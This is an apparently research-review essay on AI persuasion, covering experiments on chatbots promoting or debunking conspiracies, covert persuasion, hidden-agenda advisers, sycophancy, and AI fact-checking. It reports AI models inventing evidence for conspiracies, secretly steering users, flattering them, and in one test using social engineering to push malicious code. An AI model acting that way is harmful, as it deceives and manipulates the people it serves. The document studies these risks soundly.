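To find out whether AI makes people worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, researchers need to have it argue both sides of questions with known answers.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talk to an AI that argued either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so the AI arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the correct conclusion.

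Average belief moved by about the same amount whether the AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, was just as willing to promote conspiracies, and it raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the increase and the decrease was not statistically significant for either version. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people then moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

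Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a choice with an even clearer right answer. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30.

These results count against the 2025 paper's assumption that users will reward honest models, because users don't seem to notice dishonest ones. In the 2026 contest between humans and AI, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, people even rated the misleading AI's arguments higher, perhaps partly because it agreed with something they already half believed. Across all four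 experiments, people who talked to the truthful AI rated it slightly higher, so people don't consistently prefer being misled, though they can't be relied on to notice it.

Developers can reduce this risk. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at 11. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often argued against the theory after setting out the facts. In the rest, it still had some success by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. A fact-checking tool that assesses claims one at a time would find little to correct in those conversations.

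Newer models varied a lot in how they responded to requests to promote conspiracies. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to raise it. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that developers' specifications matter, but a propagandist can pick whichever model complies most readily.

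The beliefs the AI created in the first experiment were easy to undo, at least within minutes and with a rebuttal written for the purpose. After the AI had talked people into a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Most people who are misled outside an experiment will never get such a correction.

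The most encouraging result is that AI arguments against a theory changed what people would post much more than arguments for it did. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to post it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When arguing for the theory, Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in favour by about 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemini had no clear effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to believe. If that holds for real posts, AI-made falsehoods might spread less than the belief results suggest.

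### Do people become stubborn?

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing the stubbornness hypothesis. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists while remaining truthful. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party.

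Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who completely changed their minds dropped from 34% without a warning to 22% with the strongest one. People who had read the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing and arguing more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no detectable effect from a general warning that AI systems can be biased, which mentioned neither party.

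So suspicion weakened arguments that most economists would call sound, though nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. The AI never argued for a misconception, so the experiment didn't test how much the same warning would weaken bad arguments. If it would have cut their persuasiveness by 60%, for example, the warning would have made people better judges overall.

Just knowing that an argument comes from a machine seems to matter less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans policy messages that GPT-4o had written. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human expert, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone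 who saw the AI label believed it. The data are from July 2024, the issues were not very divisive, and calling the AI an expert may have made its messages more persuasive. Older findings are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human.

An AI label can make people more open to opposing views. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Walsh (2025) reports that Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people arguments against their own views on issues such as vaccination. Everyone read the same text, but those who thought AI had written it were more receptive, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.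 The researchers didn't test whether this openness depended on the arguments being accurate, so the label could make people just as receptive to misinformation. The effect doesn't seem to extend to news. Zoizner (2025) found that people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from sources on the other side of politics.

Most of these findings could be explained if people object more to an AI having an agenda than to its being a machine. Lu's participants were receptive because they thought AI had no agenda, while people given the partisan warning were told that it had one. The investment experiment fits less well, because the chatbot was just as influential when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Perhaps people are more resistant to a political opponent than to someone selling them something.

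People say they dislike the idea of AI campaigning. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Respondents rated contact from a chatbot as less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Yet they were no less willing to take part. Nobody in the study had the conversation, so it measures disapproval and not resistance to arguments.

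None of these experiments measured a general loss of trust in sound arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest by asking about trust in AI chatbots, which fell slightly, by a tenth of a standard deviation, after the strongest warning. But someone can distrust chatbots and still listen to doctors or read the evidence. A proper test would convince people that AI can argue well for anything, then measure how they respond to good and bad arguments from both AI and human experts. It would probably also need to run for a long time, because a habit of distrusting arguments would take time to form.

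### Paid attention and single conversations

The experiments share some limits. Researchers chose the topic or asked participants to supply one, and paid participants for their attention. In the contest with human experts, people earned about £12 an hour and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people spend that long discussing a topic like rent control with a stranger, and those who would refuse might also be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that the long, fact-heavy conversations that work best may be the hardest to get people to have.

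Participants also usually heard one AI argue one side of one issue. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a world where AI argues on every side and other AI systems check the claims. Costello and colleagues came closest to this when they followed the misleading AI with a correcting one, but the correction always came second. No participants in these experiments had to choose between two AIs arguing with each other, and none could consult a fact-checking assistant during the conversation.

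Most of the researchers measured opinions only minutes after the conversation. The follow-up after five to ten months is unusually late and shows how quickly the effect of one conversation fades, but many people now talk to AI every day. Repeated conversations might add up to a lasting change, or people might get used to the technique and stop being swayed by it.

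## Evidence from AI systems in use

If people talk to AI every day, its influence could build up over weeks in a way that one paid conversation wouldn't reveal. Kalla (2026) tested this in a preregistered field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

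Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 would move someone from the middle past about 1% of others, and 0.36 would move them past about 14%. On a two-way measure of support for the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

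Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. The tiny effect could mean that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, or that the covert arguments didn't persuade those who did. If the topic came up too rarely, a chatbot that slanted its answers on many subjects would have more chances to influence people.

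The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, which came last, so its effect had less time to fade. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that more than half of a chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes remained after five weeks, so fading alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

### Reaching people and convincing them

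Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps. A voter first has to receive a message, and then accepts or rejects it. Most experiments measure only the second step because researchers pay people to listen.

If 5% of voters had an open conversation with a persuasive AI, and these conversations shifted them by an average of 21 percentage points, the average shift across all voters would be about 1 point (0.05 × 21). That could decide a close election, but the calculation assumes that these voters respond like paid participants and that the other side does nothing similar.

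Getting 5% of voters to talk to an AI may be hard. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI agents to text voters. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied at all, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 who reply and 170 to 340 who stay engaged for that long. Even if the conversations shifted everyone who replied by 21 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would be under 0.4 points.

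Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, gives an even lower figure of 73 people out of 8,000 who were willing to talk politics with an AI.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but they thought ordinary methods were much easier to scale up. The chatbots in their experiments were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. Newer models have since done better than advertisements, so the cost per persuaded voter has probably fallen, though better models don't by themselves make more people willing to listen.

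Simon (2026) makes the same point about attention in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and adds that shifting a view someone already holds is harder still.

### Where the persuasion should have shown up

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by AI advertising should have helped Republicans.

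The election result is weak evidence for Tadepalli's view. An AI-generated advertisement may be an ordinary video that was cheaper to make, which is quite different from a 14-minute argument with a chatbot. A party can also gain votes from its advertisements and still lose for other reasons, and the last polls would already include any effect the advertisements had by then. The low reply rate to campaign texts is much better evidence.

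Foreign influence operations are a more direct test, because the people running them have few scruples. OpenAI's first report on such operations, published in 2024, covered five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many faked engagement by using ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. However, models were much weaker then.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for Forethought, Linch (2026) observes that industries that depend on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other office work does, and much less than software engineering does. If AI were already better than most professionals at selling, one would expect sales departments to use it more. Linch places AI's persuasive ability between that of experts and the very best humans in laboratory conversations, but only between that of the median person and the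 median professional outside the laboratory.

These rankings are rough. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch warns that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI is, partly because persuasion includes building relationships and directing attention as well as winning arguments.

### Influence that would be hard to see

A covert campaign that succeeded would leave less evidence than one that was caught, and OpenAI can report only the operations it finds. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, outside researchers had undisclosed AI accounts debate with users. The forum avoids the attention problem because its users invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers stopped after an ethical backlash. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, Reddit authorised moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments only after the experiment had become public.

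*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other reported uses. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to expand recruitment. In one of AISI's own tests, a model attempting a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI acknowledges that these cases don't show how effective AI influence is.

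Kalla's experiment shows that secrecy doesn't make persuasion powerful. But shifting every voter by 1 point would move average opinion about as much as having a conversation with 5% of voters that shifted each of them by 21 points. If the 1-point effect is real, an assistant with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't need to influence any of them very much to shift average opinion.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, found that models were most persuasive when their instructions matched the position they already leaned towards. Kalla's chatbot pushed people in opposite directions because it argued against whatever each person believed. A popular assistant with its own lean would push most of its users the same way, even if nobody planned it.

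People are also starting to bring political questions to AI themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have been getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to increase with chatbot use because someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has already given it their attention.

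*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, since most people will continue to consume little political news. It describes a greater danger from governments that control AI development, which could build their preferred narratives into the technology. Such governments could influence people who never agreed to a debate.

Linch still considers superhuman persuasion one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about, but now thinks it somewhat less likely to arrive before AI has fully automated AI research. This weakens one argument for preparing early. The 2025 paper predicted that AI would disrupt people's reasoning before anyone could use AI to govern the problem competently, and that gap would be shorter if superhuman persuasion arrived later.

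### AI as a fact-checker

The benefits of AI fact-checking are easier to observe because X now lets AI systems write Community Notes, though human raters still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in notes that raters found helpful and X showed broadly. Most of the helpful AI notes were on posts where no human had proposed a note, so AI seems to be extending the system's reach more than replacing its volunteers. Human writers often do well on fast-moving or nuanced subjects.

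*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared one AI writer's fact-checking notes on X with notes written by humans. Raters gave "helpful" status to 18% of the human notes and a smaller share of the AI notes, but they marked only 1.1% of the AI notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. Average helpfulness scores were similar. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later and they collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalises. It still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers, so a minority of skilled people presumably write a large share of the good human notes.

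A note needs support from raters who usually disagree, so each successful AI note has passed a rough test of whether it appeals across political lines. This is some evidence against a general stubbornness towards AI arguments, at least among people who volunteer to rate short factual notes. AI can write as many notes as anyone wants, but the time volunteers have to rate them limits how many can succeed.

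Many users skip this process and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared Grok's verdicts on 600 posts with those of Perplexity, another AI system.

| Grok's verdict | Posts Perplexity could resolve | Perplexity's judgement of the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | 177 | Agreed on 149 (84%) |
| False | 178 | Agreed on 142 (80%) |
| Mixed | 167 | Found 100 accurate (60%) |

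Two AI systems can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't establish that they are accurate. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in *@Grok Is This True?* (2025) that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 57.9% of the time. Their test covered 188 posts, and its three categories, including "uncertain", made agreement harder to reach. Professionals also disagree with one another, so even a perfect checker wouldn't score 100%. But a tool at this level is still far from the reliable arbiter that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for.

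People's politics affect their reactions to fact-checks more when they know which chatbot wrote them. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew they came from Grok, while reactions to Perplexity's didn't. Even a large improvement in accuracy might not help a chatbot that readers associate with one party convince the people who most need correcting. Community Notes at least requires some agreement between opponents before it publishes a note.

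### Forecasting records and trust

AI can earn trust through forecasting, because its predictions can eventually be checked against events. The ForecastBench benchmark scores AI models and people on their predictions of future events. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

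In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the best model. Lower scores are better. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with more than a year's uncertainty. If that trend held, any lead the superforecasters still have at the end of 2026 should be small.

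AI has also done well in live tournaments. A system built by Mantic, a British start-up, finished eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup against hundreds of human forecasters. So the paper's prediction about forecasting skill looks sound.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that trust earned on checkable questions might carry over to controversial ones. There is little direct evidence that any AI system's forecasting record has had this effect. Most people who ask chatbots which candidate to support don't check a forecasting leaderboard first. They seem to trust chatbots for being convenient and fluent, so people can come to trust an AI system well before it has a track record.

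Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to test whether AI's success on measured tasks extends to messier ones, and thinks the results so far are discouraging. The comparison is only partly apt, because a chatbot that nobody answers may lack an audience rather than skill. Still, it shows that a high score in a controlled setting can be a poor guide to how well a system will do outside it.

### Do users choose honest models?

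"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) assumed that users would prefer honest models and that competition would therefore favour honesty. On 25 April 2025, a month after the paper appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, praising poor ideas and validating users' doubts and anger.

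OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is some evidence against the market argument. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later thought this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

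Users' immediate reactions therefore rewarded flattery, but public complaints led to a correction within days. The quick correction is some reason for optimism. But this flattery was crude enough for people to post screenshots and laugh at it, and a model that agreed with its users a little too often would probably not attract such attention.

Experiments suggest that people like subtler forms of sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. Their experiments involved 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the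 AI more and were more willing to use it again.

Users who detect a hidden agenda have more reason to reject it than to reject sycophancy, which at least gives them something they want. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Some advisers were neutral, some had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and some had both that instruction and a set of established influence tactics.

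The misaligned advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option about five- to eightfold, but most people still found them helpful. For financial decisions, 79% and 87% of participants found the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, the figures were 76% and 87%, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser.

In these ratings, people making financial decisions called both kinds of misaligned adviser helpful less often than the neutral one, so a market might slowly reward honest financial advice. For emotional decisions, people called one of the two misaligned advisers helpful almost as often as the neutral one. People can compare the prices of two fitness trackers, but they have no similar check on advice about a friend. Real customers would also learn more than these participants did. For example, they would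 soon find out if they tried to buy a product that didn't exist.

The market claim therefore seems most plausible where mistakes become obvious. A company that buys AI for programming can see whether the code runs, and will switch to another AI if it doesn't. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister can't check the answer in the same way, and may well choose an assistant that agrees with them.

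### Viral ideologies and ignored ideas

Direct evidence on the other two harms is thin. The nearest thing to an AI-made viral ideology is a set of quasi-mystical beliefs about spirals, recursion and awakened AI that some chatbot users began posting in 2025. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected many cases, mostly from Reddit, in which a chatbot took on a mystical persona and its user then published manifestos on its behalf. Some users also posted prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, which gave the ideas a way to spread.

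This resembles the mechanism in the 2025 paper, but Lopez's cases don't show how many people held the beliefs or how long they kept them. People who already liked mysticism may have found a new outlet for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse feared that someone would deliberately search for the most contagious version of an idea, but no one seems to have done that here. The extremist recruitment that AISI mentions is a better-established danger, but it spreads ideologies that existed before AI.

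Cases of AI-generated crucial considerations being ignored are even harder to document. A researcher would have to find an important idea that AI had produced, show that it was right, and show that institutions dismissed it because it came from AI, not because they were busy or unconvinced. There is no well-documented case of this. The absence of cases is only weakly reassuring, because an idea that everyone had ignored would be unlikely to appear in the record.
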